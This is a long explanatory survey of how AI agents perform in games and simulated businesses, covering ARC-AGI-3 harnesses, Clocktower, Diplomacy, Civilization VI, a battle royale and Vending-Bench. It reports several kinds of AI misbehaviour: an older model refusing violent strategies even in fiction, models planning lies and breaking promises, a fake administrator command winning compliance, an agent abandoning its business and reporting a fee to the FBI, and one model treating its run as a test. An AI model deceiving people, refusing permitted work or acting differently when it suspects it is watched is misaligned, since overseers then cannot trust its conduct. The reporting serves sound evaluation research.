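Opus 4.6 had the highest score at the launch in March. Its figure includes a correction from April, when ARC Prize changed its baseline from the second-best player to the median player and raised the cap on a level's score from 100% to 115%. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) dates the Opus 5 result to 24 July and covers only one setting of reasoning effort because time was short. ARC Prize published *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* on 3 September.

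The newer models also wrote down their theories more precisely. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, Opus 5 was the first model that ARC Prize saw translating the games into algebra, including equations for reflections. Astra expressed the mechanics of a game as logical rules and invented its own shorthand for tracking the position. A precise rule predicts the next grid, so the agent can notice when the rule is wrong, which is much harder with a vague theory such as that a game is "like Tetris".

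Training on similar games may account for some of the rise. The Foundation suspects that developers had, deliberately or not, trained their models on many puzzles resembling its two earlier benchmarks. One piece of evidence is that a Gemini model used the benchmark's colour numbering, which wasn't in its prompt. To make such training less useful, the Foundation made the semi-private games different from the public ones. This lowers the risk, but no one can tell from scores alone how much a model has trained on similar games.

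### Memory or strategy?

ARC Prize published two scores for Astra that day. On the same semi-private games, the model scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another, the Provider Adapter. The higher-scoring run cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

OpenAI had explained the likely reason in July. Its models write private reasoning before each reply, and the official harness discarded this reasoning after every action. GPT-5.6 Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. A grid has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell only about 42 grids fit. At one grid per action, Opus 4.7's 136 actions on one level of ar25 would have taken up about three times that limit.

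OpenAI changed two settings. One kept the model's private reasoning from turn to turn, and the other, called compaction, summarised old messages instead of deleting them. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much text. OpenAI reported both scores itself. They aren't comparable with Opus 5's 30.16%, which came from the harder semi-private games, although some headlines compared them.

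The Provider Adapter likewise preserves reasoning and compacts long conversations, and with it Astra's reasoning effort had little effect on its score. With the Standard harness, the score rose from 38.6% at medium effort to 62.7% at maximum. With the adapter, it stayed above 98% from medium effort upwards, and TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports 96.7% with reasoning effort set to none. At that setting there should be little private reasoning to preserve, so the summaries produced by compaction may account for much of the high score. OpenAI reported only the combined effect of its two settings on the score, so their separate contributions remain unclear.

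Other harnesses give the model a method as well as memory. In one approach, the model writes its theory of the game as a program. The harness then runs the program on every move made so far and checks whether it predicts the grids that followed. If it does, the model can use the program to search for a winning sequence of moves, then play only that sequence in the real game.

This would probably have helped Opus 4.7 in ka59. A program in which a click teleports the character would have failed at the first click that did something else. The program can also include the goal, as a test of whether a position is a win. The test "all targets filled" would have failed when the agent filled them and the level continued. But a correct test for winning is harder to find than a correct rule of movement, because every action provides evidence about movement, while only the end of a level shows what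 a win looks like.

Schema is a harness of this kind. Its announcement, quoted by westurner on the forum Hacker News, claims 99% on the public games with Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and 95.35% with GPT-5.6 Sol. On the same games, ARC Prize measured 4.9% for Opus 4.8 without such a harness. TNW reports that Opus 5 cleared every level with NVIDIA's harness, AVO, but doesn't say which games NVIDIA used. An agent can clear every level and still score below 100% if it takes far more actions than a person would need.

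The Foundation objects that such harnesses measure the ingenuity of the people who built them. It hired researchers to write harnesses with three public games in mind, then tested the harnesses on the full public set. With one of them, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of the game tr87 but stayed at 0% on another game, bp35. The Foundation concludes that such gains don't carry over to unfamiliar games. The example only partly supports this, because neither game was among the three, yet the harness helped on tr87. The tr87 result does show that Opus 4.6 could read the grid and carry out a winning plan once it had the right strategy.

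This objection doesn't apply to letting a model keep its reasoning, which gives it no information about what to try or what a win might look like. The people who set the baseline remembered why they had made their earlier moves, so a model that forgets its reasons after every action has a handicap they didn't have. The 99.9% figure therefore seems fairer for comparing Astra with people. It also implies that Astra worked out the goals of nearly all the games. ARC Prize found that Astra used fewer actions than the median tester on 96% of levels.

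The Standard harness looks fairer for comparing models because it treats every company's model the same way, but its fairness is disputed. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* describes a disagreement over whether ARC Prize had connected to OpenAI's models through an older interface that lacked features Claude's interface offered. If it did, the difference in interfaces explains part of the gap between 7.8% and 30.16%. Much of the press compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which is a worse comparison because the two figures come from different harnesses.

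Memory alone raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, while Schema's builders reported 95.35% with their harness. The gap suggests that Sol also lacked a method for investigating the games, although Schema's builders may have tuned their harness to the public games. Astra didn't need to be given a method, since it wrote its own rules and shorthand. An instruction to write down a theory and test it is guidance about how to explore, much like the hint that helped GPT-4 with the slot-machine buttons. Newer models seem to need less of this guidance.

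Some harness builders have reached a similar view. *Our production SDK hit 99.95 on ARC-AGI-3*, in which the vendor Strands Agents promotes its own product, cites research on an agent that kept its history in an external log and looked up only the relevant parts. The agent scored about as well as Schema with about a fifth of the text, which suggests that a good record of past moves can replace much of the special machinery. ARC Prize reports that Tufa Labs, one of the winners at the first milestone of the 2026 ARC Prize competition, found that hand-crafted tools made its agent worse. Tufa's agent discards its oldest messages, much as the official harness did, so agents can make progress without long memory.

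### The same kind of game with the rules supplied

ARC-AGI-3 has no version that displays the rules, although *Reason to Play* recommends one for comparison. The 118 small arcade games in *GVGAI-LLM* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) come closest. Like ARC-AGI-3, they use grids, drawn here with letters and symbols, but the prompt includes the rules, the goal, the legal actions and the player's position at every step. A typical rule is that when the agent touches a key, the key disappears and the agent then has it.

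GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, won 10% of its games. It failed completely on 477 of the 540 levels, and only about half of its moves had a useful effect. On six selected games, other models also had uneven results. DeepSeek-R1 won half of its Sokoban games, while Gemini 2.0 Flash rarely completed anything. Li and colleagues found that models often misjudged where things were and confused one symbol with another.

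Knowing the goal was far from sufficient for those models. If one of them had failed at ARC-AGI-3, the failure would have been weak evidence about its ability to infer goals, because it might have failed even if it had known the goal. The models are too old for us to draw the same conclusion about current ones.

Memory also mattered less in these games. Agents normally handled each step without any history, but Li and colleagues tried adding up to 20,000 tokens of it (a token is a word or part of one). Win rates didn't improve in most games, and mistakes in earlier reasoning tended to compound. The difference from ARC-AGI-3 is probably due both to the age of the models and to whether the rules were stated. An agent can often choose well without knowing what happened before if the prompt contains the rules and the whole position, but it can learn unstated rules only from its past moves.

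### Thirty hours with no goal at all

ARC-AGI-3 has a goal that agents aren't told, whereas *Is this machine playing?* (Cloos, Norelli and colleagues, 2026) gave agents no goal. Thirteen agents running Claude Opus 4.7 each controlled a body on a simulated island with hills, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. The harness told each agent to begin, and told it to continue whenever it stopped. Every hour, the harness reset the island and the conversation but kept the agent's notes.

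Over thirty hours, the agents set themselves tasks. They climbed hills, built towers, spelled names with cubes and used the rock for bowling. One discovered that throwing the rock hard produced extra cubes. Some rested, and when prompted to continue, they replied with a single full stop.

This island had no correct goal for the agents to infer. A file also described them as curious and easily bored, which biased their choice of goal. The experiment is therefore about how agents choose their own goals, and it can't show whether they would recognise a goal that somebody else had in mind.

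After letting agents explore an island freely, Cloos and colleagues gave them four measurable goals, such as building the tallest tower in a fixed time. Agents with thirty hours' experience generally beat newcomers. Deleting a technique from an agent's notes made it worse at the task that needed the technique, and deleting a false belief made it better. Opus 4.7 scored 0.18% on ARC-AGI-3, where a false belief about clicking ruined its game of ka59. A mistaken note did less harm on the island, because an agent had hours to discover the error. One agent had recorded that the rock could not be placed anywhere, but it tried again later at a greater height and succeeded.

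### Puzzles without other players

ARC Prize acknowledges that its games are deterministic, with fixed mechanics and goals. The same action in the same position always has the same result, and nothing changes until the agent moves. One wrong prediction therefore refutes a rule, which is why testing a program against past moves works so well.

A human or artificial opponent is harder to learn about than a puzzle. If a player who has chosen rock five times then chooses scissors, the player may still prefer rock, or may have dropped the habit after noticing that the agent was exploiting it. An agent needs many observations to learn about an opponent, who may be studying the agent in return and, unlike a puzzle, can react to the agent's theory.

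An agent playing with or against others also has more than one goal to infer. It has to work out what a partner is trying to do and whether they share a goal. What other players say is also evidence, but it may be false. None of this comes up in ka59, where the targets stay in place however openly the agent pursues them.

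## Long games of alliance, deception and teamwork

In Blood on the Clocktower, a party game similar to Werewolf and Mafia, players work out who is on their side while some of the others lie to them. *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win* (Patel, 2026) describes hundreds of games that language models played against each other. Patel, who hosts an interview podcast, spent about $20,000 on the experiment.

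A few players form the evil team, and the rest are good. The evil players know each other from the start, and one of them is the Demon. A good player knows only their own role, which gives them a special power, such as learning something about another player. Every day all the players vote on someone to execute, and every night the Demon secretly kills someone. The good team wins by executing the Demon, and the evil team wins if it kills off the good players first. Evil players therefore need a cover story that fits what the others already know and anything they learn later.

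### What a lead of 430 points means

Patel's ranking comes from 386 games. In each game, copies of one model played the whole good team and copies of another played the whole evil team. The ranking uses Elo ratings, a system from chess in which the gap between two ratings predicts how often the stronger side wins. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, is at the top. It is about 430 points above Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February. If the gap is *d*, the stronger side's chance of winning is

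1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)).

Every 400 points therefore multiplies the odds of winning by ten. A gap of 430 points gives odds of 10^(430/400), or 11.9 to 1, which is a 92% chance of winning. This figure is a prediction from the ratings, which draw on all the games, not a count of games between these two models. If the true gap were 100 points smaller or larger, Astra would still win 87% or 95% of the time.

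The formula treats skill as a single number, but Clocktower rewards both lying well and spotting lies. According to Blanco (2026), in *El benchmark donde las IA mienten para ganar*, a web-hosting company's blog post summarising Patel's results, OpenAI's models lead because of their play on the good team, where they are more sceptical of isolated evidence. The two companies' models lie almost equally well. If so, the ranking reflects how hard a model is to fool more than how well it deceives others.

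Clocktower Radio, a separate ranking for the same game, gives each model's win rate on the good and evil sides. In May 2026 its top two models had almost the same rating, 1747 and 1743. The leader, Kimi K2.6, won 76% of its games as good and 74% as evil, while MiMo-V2.5-Pro won 88% as good and 58% as evil. The ratings are based on only 34 and 26 matches, with margins of error of about 100 points either way. On the usual Elo scale, Kimi K2.6's chance of beating an average model could be from 69% to 88%.

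Foaster's *Round-robin results, role-conditioned Elo, and early behavior signals* ranks models at Werewolf, with a separate rating for each role. GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a clear lead in its first table. The Decoder reports that two werewolves played against four villagers, and that each pair of models played ten games per role.

Game Arena, a platform run by Google DeepMind and Kaggle, ranks models at chess, Werewolf and poker. According to The Decoder's *Gemini models dominate new AI rankings for strategic board games*, chess tests logical thinking, Werewolf tests communication and detecting deception, and poker tests handling risk and incomplete information. Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash led all the rankings in February 2026. Google makes both models and owns Kaggle. The order has probably changed since, because newer models such as Astra came out later that year.

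A high rank in one game does not reliably predict a high rank in another. In *The Better Angels of Our Machines*, nine different models won titles across seventeen games. DeepSeek's cheap V4 Flash won six, including Mafia, while Gemini 3.1 Pro won at chess and GPT-5.5 at poker. Results from short contests are even less informative. Freedom Bunker's *FINISH HIM* (2026) reports that teams of GPT-6.1 Sol beat teams of Claude Opus 5.5 by six rounds to three in Bed Wars, a Minecraft team game, but two equally good teams would produce a score at least that lopsided about half the time.

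### A minion who offers to be executed

Patel found individual games more striking than the ranking. In one of them, Astra played the evil team against Claude Opus 5.5:

1. The Demon, playing under the name Harper, claims to be the Investigator, a good role that learns who the evil players might be.
2. Another evil player, Alex, is the Baron, whose power helps the team even after his death. He privately suggests that Harper accuse him: "I'm expendable, especially if an Undertaker can see Baron and bolster Harper."
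3. Harper accuses Alex, and the table executes him.
4. The Undertaker, a good player who can learn an executed player's role, announces that Alex was the Baron and concludes that Harper's information was real.
5. Harper becomes the most trusted player at the table, kills the good players one by one, and wins.

The evil team has to keep the Demon alive, but the rules don't specify how. Here the team pursued the subgoal of winning trust for the Demon, and to do that it tried to let the Undertaker discover a true fact that would support Harper's lie. Alex had to foresee what a player on the good team might learn after his death and decide that the team could do without him. Human players of Mafia often sacrifice a teammate to gain trust, which they call "bussing", so Astra may have known the general trick from its training, but it still had to recognize that the trick fitted these roles.

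The trick works only on players who don't expect it. Suppose the other players think Harper is equally likely to be honest or lying, and an honest Investigator's accusation is always right. If a lying Demon would never accuse a teammate, the Undertaker's discovery proves that Harper is honest. If a lying Demon would do so half the time, the discovery raises the probability that Harper is honest only from 50% to 67%, since 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.25) = 0.67. The Opus 5.5 team seems to have reasoned as if a lying Demon would never accuse a teammate.

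In another game, Opus 5.5 played the evil team against Opus 4.6. This time the Saint was Harper, a good player whose execution would immediately win the game for the evil team. The good players had correctly identified Jules as the Demon, but one of his teammates had a power that would make her the new Demon if he died. She noted in her private reasoning that the "town wouldn't have any way to know", so she joined the call to execute Jules and proposed that if the game continued after his death, the players should execute Harper the next day. If it did continue, the good players would conclude that Jules had been innocent and that Harper had misled them. Harper was so sure about Jules that he agreed. Jules used his last words to hold everyone to the deal.

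### What the ranking, the reasoning and the transcripts can establish

A win rate shows that one model beats another in a given game and harness, but not how. Astra could have earned its rating by voting more sensibly than its opponents, without making any clever sacrifices.

A player's private reasoning can be evidence that a false statement was a lie, or that a move was a means to a further goal. Without it, the heiress's demand for Jules's execution would look like a blunder by an evil player. Private reasoning isn't proof, because models sometimes act against what they wrote, as Schmied and colleagues found with slot-machine buttons. But the heiress's reasoning is more credible because it came before her speech and explains the speech's odd condition about Harper.

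Patel picked these two games because they impressed him, so they show that models have attempted such schemes, but not how often they do or how often the schemes backfire. A sacrifice leaves the evil team one vote short and might lose more games than it wins. Blanco reports that the project has published 538 games with every player's reasoning, so a researcher could check this by counting all the offers of sacrifice and comparing the results with those of similar games without one.

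Patel writes that the games also show limits in how models reason and plan over long stretches. In both of his examples, the losing team drew a firm conclusion from a single piece of evidence when it should have left the question open.

### Diplomacy, with little advice and with a lot

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players each control a European power before the First World War. The first to hold 18 of the 34 supply centres wins. Players negotiate, then secretly write orders that all take effect at the same time. A unit usually needs another unit's support to push out a defender, so players rely on each other's promises, which the rules don't enforce.

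In 2022 Meta's Cicero reached a human level of play at Diplomacy. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) reports that Cicero combined a language model with planning algorithms and needed extensive training on games between people. It also cites a 2024 analysis by Wongkamjan and colleagues, which attributes Cicero's success mainly to strategy rather than communication. Cicero is weak evidence about agents that receive only a goal, because its developers built it for this one game.

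Duffy and colleagues wrote a harness that lets general models play Diplomacy without special training. In their main comparison, the tested model plays France against six copies of Devstral-Small, a small open model, in 20 games that stop in the game year 1925. The researchers kept the instructions minimal to avoid biasing how the models played, but the harness still gathers much of the information for them. For each unit, it lists the nearest enemies, the nearest supply centres the player doesn't control, and the shortest paths to them. It also lists all legal moves and keeps a private diary for each player. None of this is strategy advice, though the list of nearby centres does suggest targets.

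The score adds up the years France survives, the supply centres it holds at the end and, if it wins, the years left until 1925. The published scores fit a count of years from 1900, so a France that survives to the end with its three original centres scores 25 + 3 = 28. OpenAI's o3 averaged 41.2, Kimi K2 40.6 and Gemma 3 12B, the weakest model, 29.4. The difference between o3 and Kimi K2 is well within the margins of error. A late win adds little to the score. Winning in 1925 with 18 centres scores 43, compared with 42 for surviving to the end with 17 centres and no victory. A model could therefore rank near the top while regularly failing to win.

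With minimal instructions, the weaker models wasted many turns by ordering their units to hold still. Duffy and colleagues rewrote the prompt three times to make them attack, with these results for Mistral-Small:

| Prompt | Example of the advice | Share of orders to hold |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Minimal instruction | 58.9% |
| First revision | Support your own attacks first, then those of allies | 45.8% |
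| Second revision | "Nearly every hold is a wasted turn" | 40.8% |
| Third revision | "HOLDS = 0% WIN RATE", and the plan must include capturing at least one centre | 24.1% |

As France, Devstral-Small won three of ten games with the baseline prompt and nine of ten with the third revision. If the prompt had made no difference, a gap this large would arise only about 2% of the time. The model was therefore able to win regularly but didn't find the necessary style of play by itself, much like the NetHack agent that could deal with boulders only after someone told it to. Some of the gain came from skill the prompt taught rather than from effort, since the third revision also included more examples of support orders, and a larger share of the models' orders succeeded.

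Orders succeeded more often when the researchers left earlier orders out of the prompt, because those orders tended to influence the models. The smallest Gemma 2 model showed a similar tendency when choosing slot-machine buttons.

Facts about a game can be hard to separate from advice on how to play it. Freedom Bunker describes a tournament in the fighting game Mortal Kombat II between Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Each model wrote its own program to describe the fight to it. After practice games, the descriptions from Claude's program began to include advice to walk forward and throw an uppercut whenever its spear hit. The rules required the model to choose its own moves, so the organiser replaced the advice with a statement that the spear had hit and the opponent was dizzy. Claude then won all six games, so it evidently didn't need the advice to win, although nobody played a full set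 with the advice for comparison.

### Broken promises

Duffy and colleagues also checked whether four models kept their promises in eight games each. One copy of GPT-4o picked out the promises and another judged whether the next orders kept them. The share of promises broken ranged from 35.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 51.2% for Kimi K2.

All four models broke 60% to 78% of their promises to support another player's unit or join an attack, but only 10% to 30% of their promises to stay neutral. The researchers see this as a sign that models understand how promises limit their strategy and break the most restrictive ones. But some of the apparent betrayal may be incompetence. A player can stay neutral by doing nothing, whereas supporting an ally requires a correctly written order for the right unit and the right move. Models often got such orders wrong, and the judges counted a failure to act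 as a broken promise. Comparing the models' private diaries with their orders might show which broken promises were deliberate.

In a separate experiment, the researchers told a model playing Turkey how to win over hostile neighbours, all played by Mistral-Small. Lies improved a neighbour's attitude 11% of the time, while appeals to reason, empathy or fairness rarely worked. A fake administrator's command to obey worked 31% of the time. The experiment shows that lying can work against a gullible model, but not whether the model playing Turkey would have chosen to lie, because the prompt told it which method to use.

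These models date from mid-2025 or earlier. Astra and Opus 5.5 planned lies in Clocktower without anyone telling them which lie to use, although the game requires evil players to deceive.

### Playing on the same side

In Dungeons & Dragons, characters with different abilities fight as a party, so the players can cooperate without worrying about traitors. Wargamer's *Scientists made AIs play D&D with each other* reports on a University of California San Diego study presented in December 2025. Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 played 27 combat scenarios with each other and also played against 2,000 people. The study's six measures mostly tracked whether the models followed and remembered the rules. The researchers judged Claude 3.5 Haiku the most reliable and DeepSeek-V3 the least.

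Some characters behaved oddly. Paladins (holy knights) made heroic speeches while stepping into the line of fire, and goblins taunted their enemies mid-fight. The researchers don't know why. One possible reason is that the agents had to stay in character as well as fight, and the quality of their acting was one of the six measures. Charging while making a speech is poor tactics but rather good acting for a paladin. Running the same fights without asking the agents to act would show whether the speeches came from trying to stay in character.

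Following the rules is also a different skill from working as a team. A party can win because its members help each other or because one strong member makes up for the rest. The newer benchmark *DungeonBench* (2026) covers far more of the game, including characters from level 1 to level 20 and supplies that must last several fights. It tests tactical choices in combat but not cooperation under hidden information, so it can't establish how well agents work as a team either.

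Clocktower tests teamwork, but each of Patel's teams consists of copies of one model. Copies may predict one another easily because they reason alike. Cooperating with another company's model, or with a person, could be much harder. An experimenter could test this by replacing one member of a winning team with a different but equally strong model and measuring any drop in the win rate.

### A threat that grew for a hundred turns

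Long games also test whether an agent notices slow changes that threaten its plan. *I Gave an AI a Civilization to Run. It Built a Nuke* (2026), a blog post by a developer who builds AI for governments, describes agents playing Civilization VI, a strategy game in which players build empires over hundreds of turns. There are six ways to win, including through science, culture, religion and diplomacy. An agent given only the goal of winning must choose one of these ways and stop its rivals from winning first by another.

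In one game, the agent had a strong trade network, allies on every border and a diplomatic victory within reach, but French culture had been spreading to every city on the map for about a hundred turns, a third of the game up to that point. By the time the agent noticed, it was too late to stop the spread peacefully. It built two nuclear devices and destroyed Toulouse on turn 305. France still won, through a different type of victory from the one the agent was trying to block.

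The developer blames what he calls the sensorium effect. The harness gives the agent 76 tools, and the agent sees only what it asks for. The general overview is four lines of text about the agent's own money, research and cities. An enemy soldier two tiles from a city appears only if the agent requests a list of units. A human player would see the soldier on the map without looking for it. In ARC-AGI-3, by contrast, the agent receives the whole grid every turn, so it never has to decide what to look at.

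But the harness isn't the only problem. In another game, the agent played India and built a dominant lead in science while France spread Catholicism across the map for 76 turns. The agent had tools for tracking religion and standing instructions to use them, but it still missed the threat. Detailed instructions don't help if the agent stops following them a hundred turns later. Researchers could test whether the agent forgot to check or was too attached to its own plan by adding each rival's progress towards every kind of victory to the overview. An agent that had only forgotten to check would then react in time.

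The attack on Toulouse is weak evidence of how a model would behave outside a game, because nuclear weapons are an ordinary part of Civilization. It does show that the agent kept pursuing its goal after a serious setback. These accounts each come from a single game, so they can't show how often agents miss a slow threat.

### Seeking a truce when only one can win

In *A Robot is Sprinting Towards You*, Liang (2026) put eleven models into a battle royale, which the last survivor wins. The models moved around a two-dimensional map with weapons, armour and cars, and a shrinking zone pushed them together. Each model knew the others only by an assigned letter. Between games, each could edit a file of notes and a description of its character, which the harness added to its prompts in the next game. Liang explained how the game worked but didn't tell the models what to write in the files.

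Grok 4.1 Fast won 13 of the 30 games, or 43%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 won five, although it kept proposing alliances and telling the others where it was. GPT-5.4 killed the most opponents, 38, but won only twice. Liang at one point calls GPT-5.4 second on the leaderboard, which doesn't match these win counts.

Thirty games among eleven players is a small sample. An average player would win about 2.7 of them, and would win five or more about 13% of the time, so Sonnet's five wins could be luck. Grok's 13 wins are too many to be luck, but its lead over Sonnet is less certain. If the two models were equally good, their 18 wins would split at least as unevenly as 13 to 5 about one time in ten. The games also weren't fully independent, because models carried their notes from one game to the next.

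Liang works for OpenRouter, which sells access to hundreds of models from different developers. He emphasises that Grok cost $0.97 per win and Sonnet $26.78, and that the usual benchmarks didn't predict the winner. Both points suit OpenRouter, which benefits when customers try many models. The counts may still be right, but an outside group should repeat the experiment before anyone uses it to choose a model.

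Sonnet sought truces, and only Grok won more often. *Battle Royale AI modelov*, a short summary on Root.cz, concludes that seeking truces made Sonnet's position much harder, but the win count doesn't support this. Sonnet may have done well because of the truces or despite them. A truce can be a sensible subgoal in this game, because a fight weakens both sides and helps the other nine players. Avoiding conflict isn't enough, though. DeepSeek V4 Flash played passively and never won, even though it was the champion at Mafia elsewhere.

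The timing of Sonnet's truce offers would help show why it made them. If it was trying to win, it should have offered truces early and broken them near the end, when only a few players remained. If its training had made it reluctant to attack, it should have kept offering them even with one opponent left, when a truce can't produce a winner. An experimenter could also keep the rules but change the story, so that players tag each other instead of killing. If a model stops offering truces in the tag version, it was probably reacting to the violence in the original. If it continues, it may be generally cooperative or may be using truces as a strategy.

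The character files make it harder to attribute Sonnet's behaviour to training. If Sonnet described itself as a peacemaker after the first game, that description was in its prompt from then on. By the thirtieth game, it may have been following its own earlier text as much as any value from training. Such descriptions strongly affected two of the models in Bin Tareaf's prisoner's dilemma. Deleting Sonnet's file halfway through the tournament would show how much its behaviour depended on the file.

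In Diplomacy, good relations with other players may hold a strong player back. Without negotiation, o3 beat Kimi K2 by 3.1 points, a gap that chance would produce only about 2% of the time. With negotiation, the gap was 0.65 points, which could easily be due to chance. Duffy and colleagues suggest that o3 was reluctant to take territory from friendly players. However, the estimates are so rough that the drop in the gap could also be due to chance.

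If an agent gives up some chance of winning for the sake of a trained value, Everitt and colleagues' formula counts the loss as low goal-directedness. That is correct for the goal of winning, but the agent is trading one objective against another rather than lacking ability or effort, and the person who set the goal may be glad of it. Liang would prefer the truce-seeking model in most settings where companies are about to use such agents. Someone who wants an agent to play a war game at full strength would have to tell it that attacking is acceptable.

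Older models sometimes refused to play at all. According to Freedom Bunker, Claude 2.1 declined to recommend violent strategies even in fiction. Its successors attack, lie and sacrifice teammates when a game calls for it, so training no longer seems to rule out such moves in general. Outside games, the AI Village project has agents pursue open-ended goals on their own computers. AI Digest's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* reports that 16 models had run there for dozens to hundreds of hours without one clear case of an agent stating in its reasoning that it would lie and then doing so. In Patel's games, by contrast, models state such plans explicitly. AI Digest did find agents making false statements that served their own interests, but these are hard to tell from mistakes without a stated intention.

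## Open-ended objectives in simulated and real businesses

Running a business is much like playing the long games. An agent has to choose its own plan and keep to it for months while others follow theirs, and money gives it a clear score. But unlike in Clocktower, lying isn't part of the rules, so an agent can fail its owner by earning too little or by earning a lot in ways the owner would never have accepted.

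### A vending machine and $500

Backlund and Petersson (2025), in *Vending-Bench*, had agents run a simulated vending machine. The two founded Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that tests how well agents run businesses. The agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day to operate the machine. Trade works like this:

1. The agent searches the web for products and wholesalers, and emails the wholesalers it finds.
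2. GPT-4o writes the wholesalers' replies, using real information about each company.
3. The agent places an order, and the goods reach its storage room a few days later.
4. A second model, which stands in for a human helper, fills the machine, sets the prices and collects the cash on the agent's instructions.
5. Once a day, a formula works out what the customers bought.

The formula uses a reference price, a normal level of sales and a price elasticity (how strongly sales react to the price), all of which GPT-4o sets for each product. Suppose a machine normally sells six cans of soda a day at $2 each, with an elasticity of −1.5. Raising the price by 20%, to $2.40, then cuts sales by 30%, to 4.2 cans. If the agent bought the cans for $1 each, its daily profit barely changes, from $6.00 to $5.88. The profit would fall much further, to $3.60, if the agent kept the $2 price but paid a wholesaler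 $1.40 per can. The weather, the day of the week and the variety of products also affect sales.

Backlund and Petersson ran nine models five times each, for up to 2,000 messages a run. They scored each run by net worth, meaning cash plus unsold stock at its purchase price. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged $2,218 and o3-mini $907. A person who worked on the task for five hours ended with $844. The other seven models averaged between $274 and $594, and four of them finished with less than they started with.

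### Agents that gave up

Even Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model, had disastrous runs. In its shortest, the agent told its helper to fill the machine on the morning of a delivery date given in an email, but the goods didn't arrive until later that day. The agent mistook the helper's error message for a system failure and announced that it was closing the business. When the $2 fee continued, it reported the charge to the FBI as a cybercrime. It answered the harness's further prompts by repeating that the business was dead, although by its own count it still had $476.

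Checking the storage room again later would have solved the problem. Other models made the same mistake about deliveries but reacted differently. Gemini 1.5 Pro put its balance at a few dollars when it had about half its money left. Claude 3.5 Haiku concluded that a wholesaler had cheated it, demanded $30,926.50 and gave the wholesaler one second to pay. After a similar mistake, o3-mini started writing out the names of its tools instead of using them, and continued for about 1,300 messages.

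A full memory doesn't explain these collapses. Sonnet's sales stopped on average 51 days after its memory had filled up, and GPT-4o mini did worse with a larger memory than with a smaller one. Even when the researchers removed the pressure of the daily fee, GPT-4o mini sold no more than before and often just waited for the next day.

The collapses started with a false belief, which is a failure of ability. The agents' behavior after that is harder to classify, because an agent that really wanted to save the business would have checked the storage room again. Nobody measured the agents' skills separately, as Everitt and colleagues did with the blocks, so we don't know how much of the shortfall came from lack of effort.

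*Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) tested more directly whether agents keep to a goal. The researchers stated the goal in the agent's standing instructions, then exposed the agent to pressure towards other objectives. Every model drifted to some degree. The best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet in an improved harness, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting. Agents drifted more as they became more likely to copy patterns from their growing context.

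The same Sonnet that resisted drift so well in Arike and colleagues' tests abandoned its vending machine in Vending-Bench. A Vending-Bench run is much longer, at about 25 million tokens. Arike and colleagues also gave their agents rival goals, while the vending agent had none and stopped because it mistakenly concluded that there was no longer a business to run. An agent can therefore stop pursuing its goal because of a factual mistake, without drifting toward another goal.

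### A full year, with dishonest suppliers

In *Vending-Bench 2*, Andon Labs' successor to the first benchmark, the agent again starts with $500 but runs the business for a simulated year. It goes bankrupt if it fails to pay the daily fee for more than ten consecutive days. It can search the internet, send emails, move stock, take notes and set itself reminders. A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. Suppliers may now overcharge the agent, switch the goods or go out of business, and unhappy customers may demand refunds.

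In the prompt, the agent's primary goal is to "maximize profits and your bank account balance over the course of ...", and the agent will be "judged solely" on that balance. Claude World's *Opus 4.6 on Vending-Bench* (2026), an unofficial blog post, gives a more strongly worded version of the instruction: "Do whatever it takes to maximize your bank account balance".

The difference matters for judging what the agents did. Someone told to do whatever it takes could reasonably conclude that ruthless tactics are welcome. But being told that only the balance counts explains how the owner will measure the work and doesn't give permission for such tactics, just as working on commission doesn't give a salesman permission to defraud anyone.

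These are average final balances for some of the models, from five or six runs each where Andon Labs gives the number:

| Model | Balance after a year |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | $35 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | $5,478 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $9,628 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | $16,484 |

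The figures for Gemini 4 Carbon and Fable 5.2 come from a Chinese news item, 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (November 2026). Carbon's lead over Astra is smaller than the ±$1,074 margin of error on Astra's score. Andon Labs has estimated that a good strategy could earn about $63,000 in the year, well above both scores.

In the original benchmark, all the main models used their tools much less after about 120 days, but Andon Labs finds that the best models now use them at a steady rate all year. These models also get low prices by bargaining persistently or finding better suppliers.

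Some newer models still pursue the goal weakly, though their failures are less dramatic than writing to the FBI. According to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*, GPT-5.1 trusted its suppliers too much. It paid $2.40 for cans of soda, and in one case it paid a supplier that had gone out of business. Longer reasoning can also have a drawback. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Opus 4.8 wrote about five times as much reasoning at maximum effort as at high effort. Its context filled up faster, so the harness had to summarise the agent's history more than twice as often, and each summary can lose details.

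Fable 5.2 suspected all year that it was taking a test. It recalled from the Vending-Bench paper that every product has an elasticity, a reference price and a base level of sales. It thought a supplier's bankruptcy was a trap and customers' complaints were exam questions. It was partly right, since the designers had planned both kinds of trouble. But it placed only small orders, missed the wholesale discounts and paid 40% more than necessary for the same goods. Andon Labs thinks the model's caution explains only part of the poor result, because it also bargained weakly and forgot things. Its balance may therefore not be a reliable guide to how it would run a shop it believed was real.

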